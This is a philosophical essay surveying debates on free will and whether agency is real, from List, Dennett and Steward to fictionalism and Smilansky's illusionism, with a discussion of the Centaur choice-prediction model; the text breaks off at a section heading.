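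An example from Wright's *Compatibilist Libertarianism* (2022) helps in judging this exchange. At the press of a button, a machine fires an atom at a slit. A red light comes on if the atom goes through, and a green light comes on if it hits the surface around the slit. The machine is deterministic, but small variations between firings change which light comes on. Someone who can see only the button and the lights would rightly say that a firing can end in red or green. Now suppose a detector measures one atom's path and shows that it will go through. It seems wrong to go on saying that *this* firing could end in green.

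List is right that the openness is more than ignorance in the everyday sense. Someone who knew everything about Mara's beliefs, desires and circumstances still could not work out what she would do, because more than one psychological state can follow the one she is in. That would be true whether or not anybody was trying to predict her. The critics are right, however, that it does not mean she could bring about either of two futures on a given evening. It concerns what can happen to someone in her psychological state, much as "red or green" concerns what can happen when the machine fires.

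List could say that ordinary people mean no more than this by "could have done otherwise". He adapts an example from the linguist Angelika Kratzer, in which a judge asks whether a murderer could have acted differently. A Vienna Circle philosopher answers that he could not, given the whole microphysical history leading up to the crime, and has plainly misunderstood the judge. Menges replies that courts have their own purposes, and asks us to imagine a physicist, Afia, who once considered becoming a lawyer. Someone who asks whether she could have become one may be asking whether she had the talent for it, whether her state of mind at the time left it open, which is List's sense, or whether any course of events leading there was actually available to her. Menges finds the third question no less natural than the second, and the answer to it is no if determinism is true.

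### A consequence argument that crosses the levels

Graham's one complaint about *Why Free Will Is Real* is that List left out the argument that persuades most incompatibilists, Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument. Van Inwagen argues that nobody can change the laws of nature or the distant past, and that if determinism is true, our actions follow from the two together, so nobody can act otherwise. List had answered this argument in a separate 2019 paper, where he called it a category mistake. He held that van Inwagen had illegitimately combined statements from physics, about the laws and the early universe, with statements from psychology, about what a person can do.

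Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, rebuilt the argument so that it includes both levels openly. He pairs each physical history with a person-level history. He then adds a bridging principle, on which a pair is open to an agent only if the person-level history is open to her *and* the physical history is physically possible. Let us call a fact unavoidable for Mara if it holds in every pair open to her. Applied to her acceptance, the argument runs:

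1. The initial state of the universe, the laws of physics and the mapping from physical to person-level states together entail that Mara accepts.
2. The initial state is unavoidable for her.
3. The laws are unavoidable for her.
4. The mapping is unavoidable for her.
5. Therefore, her acceptance is unavoidable for her.

The conclusion follows because anything entailed by facts that hold in every open pair also holds in every open pair. Birch adds that List cannot object to mixing the levels as such, since List mixes them himself when he says that psychological states depend on physical ones.

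Birch expects List to complain that the bridging principle changes the meaning of "can", which List thinks belongs to the level of persons. Birch answers that we often use the word for physical events, as when someone says that she can try to stop a virus spreading but cannot stop it mutating. He also points out that List's own definition of an open future takes account of the agent's psychological past but ignores the physical past. This assumes that the physical past does not limit what an agent can do, which incompatibilists deny.

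Birch grants that List can escape by rejecting the bridging principle. List would then have to say that Mara could have declined even though the past and the laws of nature made it physically impossible for her body to do what declining involves. The model shows that this claim is consistent but gives no independent reason to believe it. To support it, List must rely on his claim that our best explanations of action require options of this kind.

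Incompatibilists hold the entire past fixed when they ask what someone could have done. To repair List's view, Sekatskaya and Gebharter suggest holding fixed only the laws and the *agent's* past, meaning everything at the person level, and letting the hidden physical details vary. "Mara could have declined" would then mean that she would have declined if exactly the same thoughts had been realised in her brain in a slightly different way. This change makes List's view consistent, but it also makes it a version of the older compatibilism he had hoped to improve on, because what Mara could have done now depends on a past that did not happen.

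The repaired claim still implies that nothing in Mara's character, reasons or situation compelled her to accept. Someone with an overwhelming compulsion might lack even this much freedom, because his psychological state would lead to the same act however his brain realised that state.

### Luck, blame and what agency needs

If exactly the same deliberation can lead to either decision, something other than the deliberation must determine the decision. Alfred Mele objected in 2020 that, on List's account, a microphysical detail does this, and the agent has no control over that detail. Mara might reasonably feel that such a decision was a matter of luck.

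List answers by distinguishing what is possible for an agent from what is rational for her. Mara could tear up the offer and take up juggling, but only some of her options make sense given what she wants. Sekatskaya and Gebharter develop this thought with a guest at a banquet who is deciding between tea and coffee. Her deliberation leads her to take tea if it is realised in one way, and coffee if it is realised in another. In a third case, a neurological disorder or a neuroscientist's interference makes her hand shoot out and take a vodka. She has reasons for tea and for coffee, so she could endorse either choice, but taking the vodka would not be her choice at all. This answers part of Mele's objection, since the guest has a reason for whichever drink she chooses, but nothing in her thinking explains why she took tea rather than coffee.

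Menges doubts that the kind of openness List describes matters to blame. He imagines two physicists, Charlie and Dadi, who each murder Afia because she is likely to beat them to a Nobel Prize. They have the same desires, doubts and train of thought. The only difference is that Charlie's state of mind could have been realised by another physical state, which would have led him to spare her, while only one physical state could have realised Dadi's. On List's account, only Charlie could have done otherwise. If blame depended on this, we could fairly blame Charlie but not Dadi, which Menges finds very hard to believe. He recommends first working out what kind of control would make blame fair, and then asking psychologists whether people have it.

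List can reply that he treats free will as an explanatory notion and that moral responsibility requires more, including a capacity for moral thought. But both murderers have that capacity, so the reply does not explain why a difference in hidden physical details should excuse one of them. Wright adds that a theory can explain a practice without justifying it. An anthropologist may need to mention the gods to explain an ancient ritual, but that is no reason to think the ritual worked. Similarly, social scientists may need the idea of choice to explain how people behave, including how they blame one another, without showing that anyone deserves the blame.

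The same example supports realism about agency. Dadi has no alternatives in List's sense, yet he plainly acts for a reason. If so, someone can have agency without having alternatives of that kind. The collapse argument and Birch's argument threaten free will as List defines it, but not intentional agency.

List might resist separating the two, since he holds that explaining an action by someone's reasons already presupposes that she had options. But such explanations seem to presuppose options only in a modest sense. An economist who says that a shopper bought pears because she preferred them to apples assumes that apples were on the shelf, that she could afford them, and that she would have bought them if she had liked them better. All this can be true in a deterministic world with no branching at any level. Mara had the option of declining in this modest sense, which is enough for her friends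 to explain why she did not take it.

### Whether the agent has gone missing

Some realists think that List, Davidson and most of their critics accept too weak an account of agency. In *Agency and Actions* (2004), the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby objected that the causal theory leaves the agent out. Every link in its causal chain is a state of Mara or an event in her body. The theory never describes Mara *doing* anything, so she seems to be merely the place where these states and events occur.

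Hornsby allowed that reasons help to explain actions causally, but she denied that an agent's doing something can be reduced to states and events that cause one another. On her view, a person herself has causal powers, and acting is using them. That person's reasons explain why she used them as she did. Hornsby also noted that people sometimes do things on purpose by keeping still. If Mara had let the deadline pass in order to turn the job down, her desire would have had no bodily movement to cause.

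A defender of the causal theory can answer that its description of an action already includes the agent. A stomach digests a meal by releasing acid and churning its contents, and a description of those processes doesn't leave out the stomach. In the same way, Mara's accepting may *consist in* her reasons bringing about her reply. This is a good answer if defenders can specify which causal processes amount to an agent's acting, but the climber whose nerves loosen his hold shows that they have trouble doing so. The philosopher David Velleman, who raised a similar complaint in 1992, tried to account for the agent within the causal theory. He proposed that people have a desire to act in accordance with reasons, and that this desire plays the role we attribute to the agent by adding its weight to some motives and not others. But if that desire is another state of Mara, Hornsby could still object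 that the theory leaves out Mara herself.

Helen Steward thinks the trouble with the climber is a symptom of circularity in the theory. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she argued that "in the right way" has resisted definition because it really means "in the way that makes the agent the source of the movement", which is what the theory set out to explain. She suspects that talk of *bodily* movements also presupposes an agent. A clock has moving parts, but we do not think of it as having a body that it controls, and Steward takes the idea of something that owns and directs its body to be the idea of an agent.

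She also thinks that the causal theory makes action too intellectual. People pace, fidget and drum their fingers, often without any belief or desire that would explain it, and they are active when they do so. So are many animals that may have nothing as sophisticated as an intention. Steward's notion of action is therefore broader than the capacity to act for reasons. But acting for a reason is a way of acting, so anything that rules out action in her sense would also rule out agency in the narrower sense.

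Steward believes that determinism would rule out agency. To act, in her view, is to *settle* something that was not settled before. When Mara presses "send", she settles whether the firm gets her reply that evening, and she can do so only if she has the power to refrain as well as to press. If the state of the universe long before her birth had already settled the matter, nothing was left for her to settle, and she did not act. Steward therefore goes further than most incompatibilists, who say that determinism would take away our freedom or our responsibility but not our actions themselves. List's person-level openness would not satisfy her, since in his model the physical past has already settled which branch Mara will follow.

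The argument depends on what we mean by settling. A compatibilist can say that Mara settled the matter because her decision closed it, and the firm would have heard nothing without it. Earlier causes led to the acceptance only through her decision. Similarly, a judge's ruling settles a case even if every lawyer in the building could have predicted it. Steward would answer that this comparison assumes what is in dispute, since in a deterministic world the ruling too was fixed before the judge was born. But she needs to show that our ordinary idea of acting requires that the distant past did not already fix what we do. From early childhood, we see people and animals as starting their own movements. It is less clear that a child who sees a dog fetch a ball is committed to any view about the distant past.

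Steward's position also depends, unusually, on physics. If physicists established determinism, she would have to conclude either that they were mistaken or that no one has ever done anything. Quantum mechanics is indeterministic on its best-known interpretations, which supports her position. But as Graham notes, it also has deterministic interpretations, and small-scale indeterminacy may cancel out in anything as large as a brain.

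### Mechanisms and their evolution

One can be a realist without waiting for physicists to settle this, by looking inside agents for whatever makes it true that they act for reasons. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has proposed that agents have real mechanisms for keeping their representations coherent with one another. Suppose Mara believes her job starts in May, and then reads in the contract that it starts in March. If a mechanism in her detects the conflict and causes her to give up one of the two beliefs, her beliefs are coherent because of how she works, and not merely because her friends interpret her charitably.

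List infers agency from the success of a kind of explanation, but leaves open what that explanation describes. The proposed mechanisms would be a good candidate, and psychologists could test whether they exist. They would also help with the worry about the chess program. A program that only applies a fixed rule to the position on the board may have no need to reconcile one belief with another, while a person deciding whether to move abroad has to do so constantly. But people live comfortably with a good deal of inconsistency, so the mechanisms can at most be partial. Agency would then come in degrees, as List also thinks.

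In *Free Agents* (2023), the neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell traces agency back to the first living things, which had to keep themselves going in surroundings that would otherwise have destroyed them. A bacterium that swims towards food is acting on its own behalf, because what it senses matters to its survival. Nervous systems later allowed animals to respond to things at a distance, to remember, and to compare possible actions before choosing one. Humans can also think about their own reasons and plan years ahead. On this account, Mara's weighing of the job offer is a recent and more complex form of something organisms have been doing for billions of years.

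Mitchell argues that patterns of activity in the brain have their effects because of what they mean to the animal. Many neurons respond to the overall pattern of signals they receive, regardless of fine differences in its makeup. Evolution and learning have shaped these responses, so that a pattern produced by the sight of a predator leads to flight. Explaining why the animal ran requires mentioning what the pattern stood for as well as its electrical properties. This resembles List and Menzies' claim that an intention can make the difference to an action while its exact neural realisation does not, but Mitchell adds an account of how brains came to work this way.

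Mitchell also sides with Steward against determinism. He thinks that physical indeterminacy leaves open some of what happens next, and that the organisation of the whole creature settles it, so that the creature, not its particles, decides what to do. Indeterminacy alone would give Mara only chance, so her agency has to come from the organisation. But then the indeterminacy may not be necessary. Natural selection would favour an animal that can compare its options and act on the comparison over one that cannot, whether or not its particles obey deterministic laws. List cites Dennett for the view that free will evolved because flexible decision-making helped our ancestors survive, and Dennett thought this compatible with determinism. Mitchell's history is therefore good evidence that people can act for reasons, but weaker evidence that this capacity depends on an open future.

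## The view that agency is a pattern seen from a stance

Dennett also thought that evolution had produced creatures that act for reasons. But to explain what acting for a reason is, he started with an observer trying to predict a creature's behavior, and asked what the observer gains by treating the creature as having beliefs and goals.

### Three stances

Dennett's recurring example was a computer that plays chess. An opponent who wants to predict its next move can adopt any of three stances towards it:

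- *Physical stance*: she works out the move from the state of the circuits and the laws of nature.
- *Design stance*: she relies on knowing how the program should work, and assumes that it will not break down.
- *Intentional stance*: she asks what move would be best, given the position and the aim of winning, and expects the computer to make it.

The physical stance would work in principle, but a computer has too many parts for anyone to track. The intentional stance is quick, but it fails whenever the program plays badly.

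*Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011), first published in the early 1980s, sets out Dennett's rough rules for using the intentional stance. We assume the system has the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses and history, and the desires it ought to have, given its needs. We then expect it to do whatever would be rational in light of them. Dennett called anything we can usefully predict this way an intentional system. Mara is one, since her friends know she is bored at work and has read the offer, and they expect her to accept. The chess computer is one too, and Dennett thought we could establish this without asking whether it *really* has beliefs.

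The beliefs also don't have to correspond to anything inside the system. Dennett imagined two robots that act just like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely model Mary's, while Sally's program produces the same actions by a quite different method. The three are indistinguishable from the intentional stance because the same beliefs and desires can be used to predict what each will do.

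### Stich's criticism

In his early work, Dennett called beliefs and desires "idealized fictions" that we use to predict and explain action. This is a form of instrumentalism, which treats the statements of a theory as tools for prediction, not as descriptions of hidden things. It appealed to Dennett because it protected claims about what people believe from being refuted by neuroscience. If believing that snow is white required a particular type of brain state, neuroscientists might discover that the people who supposedly believe it share no such state, and we would have to conclude that they do not believe it. Dennett wanted to avoid this risk because he thought that human dignity and responsibility depend on whether we can truly say that people believe and want things.

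Stich doubted that Dennett's notion of an intentional system could legitimise our ordinary talk of beliefs and pains. He complained that Dennett promised this and then, scarcely a page later, declared that beliefs and pains, as ordinarily understood, do not exist. On Stich's charitable reading, Dennett meant to replace our ordinary notions with tidier ones that keep everything worth caring about. But it is not obvious that the new notions keep what Dennett said dignity requires. If a person's dignity depends on her truly wanting things, it may not be enough that her friends find it convenient to predict her behaviour as though she did.

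Stich also objected to Dennett's reliance on ideal rationality. Suppose Mara adds up the cost of living abroad and gets the sum wrong. She ought to believe the correct total, but a friend who saw her mistake will assume she believes the wrong one, and will predict her behaviour better as a result. Stich thought Dennett's idea would explain ordinary psychology better without the instrumentalism and the idealised rationality.

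### What makes a pattern real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defended a position he called mild realism. He asked when something we can see only from a certain point of view really exists.

Dennett's simplest example is a frame of 900 dots, arranged in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the frame shows five black bars, but random noise has changed some of the dots. Sending somebody the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. Another way to send the frame is to give the rule for the bars and list the dots that break it. Dennett defines a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

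Suppose the rule takes 60 bits to encode. Picking out any one dot takes ten bits, since ten bits can distinguish 1,024 things. If nine dots break the rule, the description takes 60 + (9 × 10) = 150 bits, a sixth of the 900 bits needed to list every dot. With 84 exceptions, it takes 900 bits and saves nothing. A more efficient code would need about 790 bits if a quarter of the dots were wrong, which is still a small saving. But if half of them are wrong, knowing the rule doesn't help in guessing a dot's colour, so there is no longer a pattern.

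People's behaviour can have patterns in the same sense. A full record of what Mara did last month would be enormous. A much shorter record could state that she wants harder work and thinks the job abroad will provide it, which accounts for her reading the contract, looking up flights and ignoring an advertisement for an easier post nearby. It would also have to list the things she did that don't fit. If it is still shorter than the full record, the pattern is real, even if nobody ever notices it.

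### Centres of gravity

Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody will find a chair's centre of gravity by taking the chair apart, yet its position determines whether the chair tips over. Critics objected to the comparison for opposite reasons. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are merely useful simplifications, whereas Dennett wanted to say that the patterns we see from the intentional stance are really there. Fred Dretske replied that he was a realist about centres of gravity. The earth pulls on every part of the moon, he said, but the resultant force acts through a point.

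Dennett answered that it matters less whether abstract objects exist than whether they are good ones. His "lost sock center" is the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but nobody has any use for it. Centres of gravity deserve to be taken seriously because they help us represent real forces, and Dennett thought beliefs do too, because they help us describe real patterns in what people do.

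Both realists and fictionalists can therefore find support in Dennett. Fictionalists can argue that nothing in Mara's brain has to correspond to her wanting the work, while realists can reply that the pattern in her behaviour exists whether or not anyone describes it. List goes further and treats the success of the stance as evidence of a capacity behind it. Dennett declined to say whether his view was a kind of realism or instrumentalism.

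The philosopher Jerry Fodor, a stronger realist than Dennett, held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in people's behaviour also exists, more clearly, as a pattern of structures in their brains. Dennett thought this pattern could instead emerge from many small processes, none of which contains it. He also thought that putting our thoughts into words makes them look more definite than they are.

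Dennett imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret the same woman differently. They agree about most of what she will do, and when they disagree, sometimes one is right and sometimes the other, with no pattern that either could use to improve. Dennett concluded that both could be describing real patterns, and that no deeper fact would make one description the true one. Suppose Brown thinks Mara went abroad for the work, and Jones thinks she went to get away from her former partner. On Dennett's view, there may be no fact about which reason she acted on. Davidson would say there is, because the reason she acted on is the one that helped cause her to accept the offer.

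He still thought that beliefs have effects. He pointed out that a sign reading "Free Lunch" would draw different crowds to a restaurant in New York and one in Tokyo, and that what passers-by take the sign to mean predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of its letters. In his view, anyone who finds a regularity like this, which she can test by varying the sign, has found a cause. This is close to List and Menzies' idea that causes are difference-makers.

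### A predictor that uses only physics

Dennett, like List, faces a problem if a being could calculate everything people will ever do from physics alone. If that being never needs to mention a belief or a goal, agency looks like something we would stop seeing if we were more intelligent.

Dennett's answer draws on the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every tick of a clock, each cell changes according to how many of its eight neighbours are on:

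- If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next tick.
- In all other cases, the cell is off at the next tick.

Anyone who knows the state of the grid and applies this rule can predict its future perfectly. Even so, larger shapes soon appear. A group of five cells called a glider travels diagonally across the grid, although no cell ever moves. In principle, a computer built out of gliders and other shapes, using about ten trillion cells, could run a program that plays chess against itself.

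Someone who applied the rule cell by cell would predict every state of this grid but might never notice that it was playing chess. Someone who did notice could skip the calculations for trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks and work out White's best move instead. Her predictions would sometimes fail, because the program might blunder or stray debris might break the machine. But she would have found a pattern that the first observer missed, and by Dennett's definition that pattern existed before she noticed it.

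A defender of the objection can reply that the starting state and the rule already describe everything that will happen on the grid, and do so much more briefly than a list of every cell at every tick. Looking for good chess moves mostly saves calculation, which a being with unlimited time has no reason to save. Dennett seems to invite this reply when he compares predictions by how much calculation they take.

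But the being would have to group Mara's movements by what she was doing in order to answer ordinary questions about her, just as it would have to group her brain states by what she wanted in order to explain her decision. Suppose her brother asks it whether she will accept the job. She could send an email, telephone, post a signed contract, or nod when the recruiter asks. These actions have almost nothing in common physically, and they belong together only because each is a way of accepting the job. Likewise, an observer of the chess-playing grid has to settle which configurations count as which moves before she can say that White has taken a rook.

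People might still find a better way to predict one another than by attributing beliefs and desires. Paul Churchland expected neuroscientists to find one so clearly superior that people would abandon the old method, except perhaps in daily life. Dennett conceded that this could happen but thought it unlikely, because a description detailed enough to remove the old method's errors would probably be too cumbersome to use.

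### A model trained to predict choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices without relying on neuroscience or explicit talk of beliefs. Centaur is a version of Llama, Meta's large language model, which had already been trained on vast amounts of text. The researchers wrote out 160 psychological experiments in plain language, including the more than ten million choices made by 60,092 participants, and trained Centaur further to predict those choices.

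They then tested it on the 10% of participants whose data they had held back. It predicted people's choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments they compared. Centaur's average score corresponds to a probability of about 64% for the choice a person actually made, against 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. The difference is consistent but small by the usual standards of psychology.

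Centaur also did well on experiments unlike those it had learnt from. It had trained on a learning task about spaceships looking for treasure, and it beat a specialised model on a version about magic carpets. It beat another specialised model on a gambling task with three options, a number it had not seen in training. On logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, it predicted people better than Llama did.

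In most of these tests, Centaur saw a person's earlier choices before predicting her next one. Behaving like a person is harder for a model when it has only its own choices to go on. Binz and colleagues tried this in three tasks and judged the results humanlike. In one, Centaur scored an average of 54.1 points and people scored 52.8. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that in further tests, including one where participants have to adapt their choices, Centaur's behaviour differed systematically from people's. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found other differences. According to Bowers (2025), Centaur sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly in a test of short-term memory, and it could respond accurately within a millisecond when asked to.

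Other critics deny that prediction of this kind explains the mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory of cognition has to describe mechanisms and rule some things out. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur could learn to reproduce data in which they did. Orr and colleagues conclude that Centaur is on the way to being a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that someone who compares only outputs may judge a system that thinks equivalent to one that does not.

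Dennett anticipated this dispute when he discussed his robots. He allowed that Sally might be a poor psychological model of Mary, since her delays and errors might not match Mary's, even though one could predict Sally's actions from the same beliefs and desires. Bowers' results suggest that Centaur is a poor psychological model of people in much the same way, but they do not show whether the people it predicts act for reasons.

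Even if a successor to Centaur predicted people almost perfectly and never mentioned a reason, this alone would not count against agency. On Dennett's definition, a pattern needs only to allow a description shorter than the full record, and finding a better description does not change that. It is also doubtful that such a model would predict without using reasons. Centaur is given instructions that state participants' goals, and it was built from a model trained on human writing, in which people constantly explain one another by their beliefs and desires. It may rely on the same patterns as Mara's friends without putting them into words, but its predictive success does not show whether it does.

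Some discoveries made with such a model would count against agency, however. Suppose researchers could predict whether people accept a job from the order in which an assistant lists the considerations, and learning what those people wanted never improved the prediction. Suppose also that when researchers changed what people wanted, the decisions stayed the same. That would be good evidence that people's reasons make no difference to decisions of this kind, though their reasons might still affect what they do the rest of the time.

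### Agency relative to a describer

Dennett's view gives the describer a role, because different people can pick out different patterns in the same behaviour. Several recent authors give the describer a larger role. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) treat agency more broadly than acting for reasons, as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. On their account, a system has agency if it is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue it. They argue that judging whether a system meets each condition requires the describer to make a choice first, and they call these choices together a *reference frame*.

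One can draw the boundary of a person holding a stick to include the stick or leave it out. Goals are even harder to pin down. One could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. Researchers who try to infer a machine's goals from its behaviour face a similar difficulty, because any behaviour is consistent with the machine being indifferent to everything. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes in its behaviour one counts as adaptation.

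Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, though they offer a philosophical argument and not a formal proof. The argument shows that a system's behaviour alone does not settle the frame, but we can have good reasons to prefer one frame to another. Saying that the broken thermostat wants 20 degrees is no more informative than saying that it always outputs 20 degrees, whereas saying that a working thermostat is keeping the room at 20 degrees sums up how it responds to many different temperatures. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could choose frames by how well they predict or explain. Once people have agreed on a frame, whether a system counts as an agent in it is no longer up to them.

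*A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) makes agency relative to what a scientific field is trying to predict. Its example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze to food. A control theorist describes it with an equation in which each part corrects its own deviation from a set level. A developmental biologist sees cooperating parts that pursue goals. A cognitive scientist denies that it is an agent, because it has no memory system and no representation of a goal. Hallgren regards each description as compressing the same behaviour for a different purpose, and says that the choices between them are not arbitrary.

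He concludes that scientists who model agency are choosing a useful compression, not discovering a property of the organism. His own example counts against this. He reports that the fields make different predictions, for example about whether the slime mould can cope with new kinds of disturbance. Researchers can test this by disturbing the organism, and the result will be a fact about the slime mould, even if each field keeps using the word "agent" in its own way.

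Drawing on sociology and anthropology, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is a status people give one another when they hold each other to account, not a property that an individual has more or less of. Whether something has this status can vary with the observer and with the social and legal setting. They compare it to a licence, noting that California has both granted and withdrawn permission for self-driving cars to operate. They also warn that a company can avoid blame for what its product does by persuading the public that the product is an agent.

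Their account fits responsibility better than it fits the capacity to act for reasons. A court can decide whether Mara is answerable for her promise to her brother, and its decision partly determines whether she is. But the account of agency they adopt also includes the ability to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose and foresee how others will react. Treating Mara as though she had these abilities cannot give them to her.

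Attributions of agency can also be wrong. Dennett considered a suggestion he associated with Richard Rorty, that the success of the intentional stance is only a matter of agreement among its users. He replied that astrologers also agree on the patterns they see, but nobody has ever got rich by betting on those patterns. Mara's friends, by contrast, can win bets on what she will do. If everyone came to believe that her assistant makes her decisions for her, they might stop blaming her for leaving her father. They would still be wrong about her if she would have turned the job down on learning that the work was dull.

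## The view that agency is a useful fiction

Mara's friends predict what she will do by talking as though she has beliefs and goals and acts on them. A fictionalist about agency wants people to keep talking this way, and thinks such talk can be worthwhile even if it is not literally true. People already say many things of this kind. They say that sunset is at 7:52 without meaning that the sun moves round the earth, or that Barb keeps Bob on a tight leash without meaning that there is a leash.

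### What a fictionalist claims

Philosophers distinguish *hermeneutic* fictionalists, who describe what speakers already do, from *revolutionary* fictionalists, who recommend a change. A hermeneutic fictionalist about agency holds that people who say "Mara decided to take the job" do not mean it literally, whether or not they realize it. A revolutionary fictionalist holds that people have meant it literally until now, and would do better to say it the way they say things when telling a story.

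The hermeneutic claim sounds wrong about Mara's brother, who does not seem to be pretending when he complains that she chose to leave their father. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Kendall Walton, whose theory of make-believe many fictionalists use, thinks speakers can take part in a way of talking that works by pretence without feeling that they are pretending. Few people feel that they are pretending when they mention a sunset, for example, though most would readily admit that the sun does not go round the earth. Mara's brother would not readily admit that she made no choice, which makes fictionalism about agency easier to believe as a recommendation than as a description.

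Fictionalists also disagree about what a speaker communicates. Suppose someone who doubts that numbers exist says "The number of apples is two". She may only be pretending to assert something. She may be reporting that, according to the story of mathematics, the number is two. Or she may be saying something about the apples, that there is one, and another, and no more. Joyce objected that the second option confuses telling a story with describing one. The third option suits talk of agency best, because Mara's friends want to tell one another something about Mara.

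Fictionalists also don't have to deny that the thing they talk about exists. Gan (2024), in *What Kind of Non-Realism is Fictionalism?*, points out that they can instead remain agnostic or hold that there is no fact of the matter. He suggests choosing between these positions by looking at what people use the talk for. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston. That explanation works only if phlogiston exists, and oxygen explains burning at least as well, so we have reason to deny that phlogiston exists. Physicists use gravitons to explain gravity but do not yet know whether the explanation is right, so we have reason to be agnostic about gravitons. Gan thinks the usual motives for fictionalism lead most naturally to the view that there is no fact of the matter.

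This test is a problem for fictionalists about agency. Predicting Mara's decision may not require that she really has reasons, since a false theory can predict well. But if her wish for harder work *explains* why she accepted, it seems she must have had that wish. List argues that no other kind of explanation could replace this one. If he is right, Gan's test favours realism. To resist this conclusion, fictionalists have to show either that neuroscientists could one day explain Mara's decision without mentioning reasons, or that an explanation can succeed without being literally true.

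### An illusion that people should keep

The philosopher Saul Smilansky also thinks that people benefit from something untrue, but he thinks they sincerely believe it. In his view, they believe in libertarian free will, a power to originate choices that makes people responsible in a way that neither earlier causes nor luck can undermine. Smilansky considers this power impossible. He calls his position illusionism, because he holds that the false belief does more good than harm and should largely continue. The Information Philosopher website quotes him as writing that "Humanity is fortunately deceived on the free will issue".

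*On the Alleged Shallowness of Compatibilism* (Lenman 2002), a study of Smilansky's *Free Will and Illusion* (2000), introduces the problem with a gentle man who becomes violent after a road accident damages his brain. He is soon in trouble with the law, but it is hard to blame him, because he did not choose his new character. A murderer who was born with a violent character did not choose his either. If we excuse the first man, we seem to have reason to excuse the second, and eventually everybody.

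Smilansky accepts this reasoning but also much of what its opponents say. He thinks that people who choose freely in the everyday sense differ from people who act under compulsion, and that justice requires us to treat them differently. A criminal with a comfortable childhood and a sound mind therefore deserves his punishment in one sense, but in another he is a victim of injustice, since becoming a criminal was ultimately his bad luck. Smilansky fears that people who saw this clearly would stop making the everyday distinction between guilt and innocence. He also thinks that justice and self-respect, without ultimate responsibility, are shallower than we take them to be.

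Smilansky (2025), in *Further Thoughts on Compatibility Dualism*, rejects many readers' conclusion that he is really a sceptic who keeps the everyday distinctions for their usefulness. He describes a woman who feels compelled to wash her hands dozens of times an hour. If therapy cures her, she gains real control over her life, even if earlier events determined that the therapy would work. He also notes that parents would be monstrous to punish a baby for waking them in the night to demand milk, but could fairly punish a seventeen-year-old for doing the same. He bases the compatibilist half of his view on respect for agency, so he does not regard Mara's capacity to act for reasons as an illusion.

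Smilansky's view, unlike fictionalism, may also be hard to put into practice openly. A fictionalist can tell everyone that agency is a fiction and invite them to carry on as before, just as a theatre audience can weep for a dead king while knowing that the actor is alive. Smilansky's view relies on sincere belief, which may not survive the news that it is false. His book *Free Will and Illusion* has so far done little to change what the public believes, but a society that took his advice seriously would need some people to know the truth and keep quiet about it. *Is Free Will a Necessary Fiction?* objects that his view could encourage systematic deception, and argues that people would be morally better off without the false belief.

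Lenman doubts that the illusion hides the lack of anything worth having. If libertarian free will makes no sense, and ultimate justice strictly requires it, then ultimate justice makes no sense either, and "incoherent nonsense is never deep". In reply to a similar worry, Smilansky had said that we can want something even if its conditions are impossible. Lenman considers a mathematician who discovers that his life's project had an incoherent aim. The mathematician can sensibly wish that he had not wasted his career, but it is much less clear that he can sensibly wish the aim were coherent. This counts against Smilansky's claim that we lack something precious. It does not show that the belief in libertarian free will is useless, since people can rely on an idea that turns out to be incoherent when they examine it.

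### Kant and the philosophy of "as if"

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant argued that a rational being can act only under the idea of freedom. While Mara weighs the offer, she cannot regard her conclusion as something her brain will produce whatever she thinks, because she would then be waiting for a result instead of deliberating. She has to see herself as the author of her judgement. Kant added that this is enough for practical purposes, and that such a being is subject to the same moral laws as one who had been proved free.

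The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger built a general theory on that "as if", and regarded Kant as a forerunner. In *The Philosophy of "As If"*, which appeared in English in 1924, a fiction is a claim that its users know to be false. Vaihinger distinguished *semi-fictions*, which could have been true, as when an engineer ignores friction, from *real fictions*, which contradict themselves. His example of a real fiction was the atom as some nineteenth-century physicists conceived it, a thing that has no size and yet carries forces. He thought that nobody could make sense of this idea but that physicists needed it. Vaihinger also counted freedom among the fictions. He argued that an act that came from nothing would have no more moral worth than one that had to happen, but that our moral and legal judgements cannot do without the idea of a free act.

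Kant is not plainly a fictionalist, because he did not think that belief in freedom was false. He held that causal laws govern things as they appear to us, and that people may be free as they are in themselves. He thought no theoretical argument could prove or refute this. His position resembles that of Gan's agnostic fictionalist, except that the agnostic withholds belief, while Kant thought morality entitles us to believe that we are free. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he imagined a prince who orders a man, on pain of death, to testify falsely against someone honest. The man may not be sure that he would refuse, but he must admit that he *could*, because he recognises that he ought to. Kant concluded that our awareness of duty reveals our freedom to us, so someone who only pretended to be free would not be accepting his argument.

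His claim about deliberation is also weaker evidence for freedom than it may appear. On Pereboom's account, Mara has to assume when she deliberates that her reasons matter, which is an assumption about agency, but she does not have to assume that nothing determined those reasons.

### Toon and Wallace on the mind

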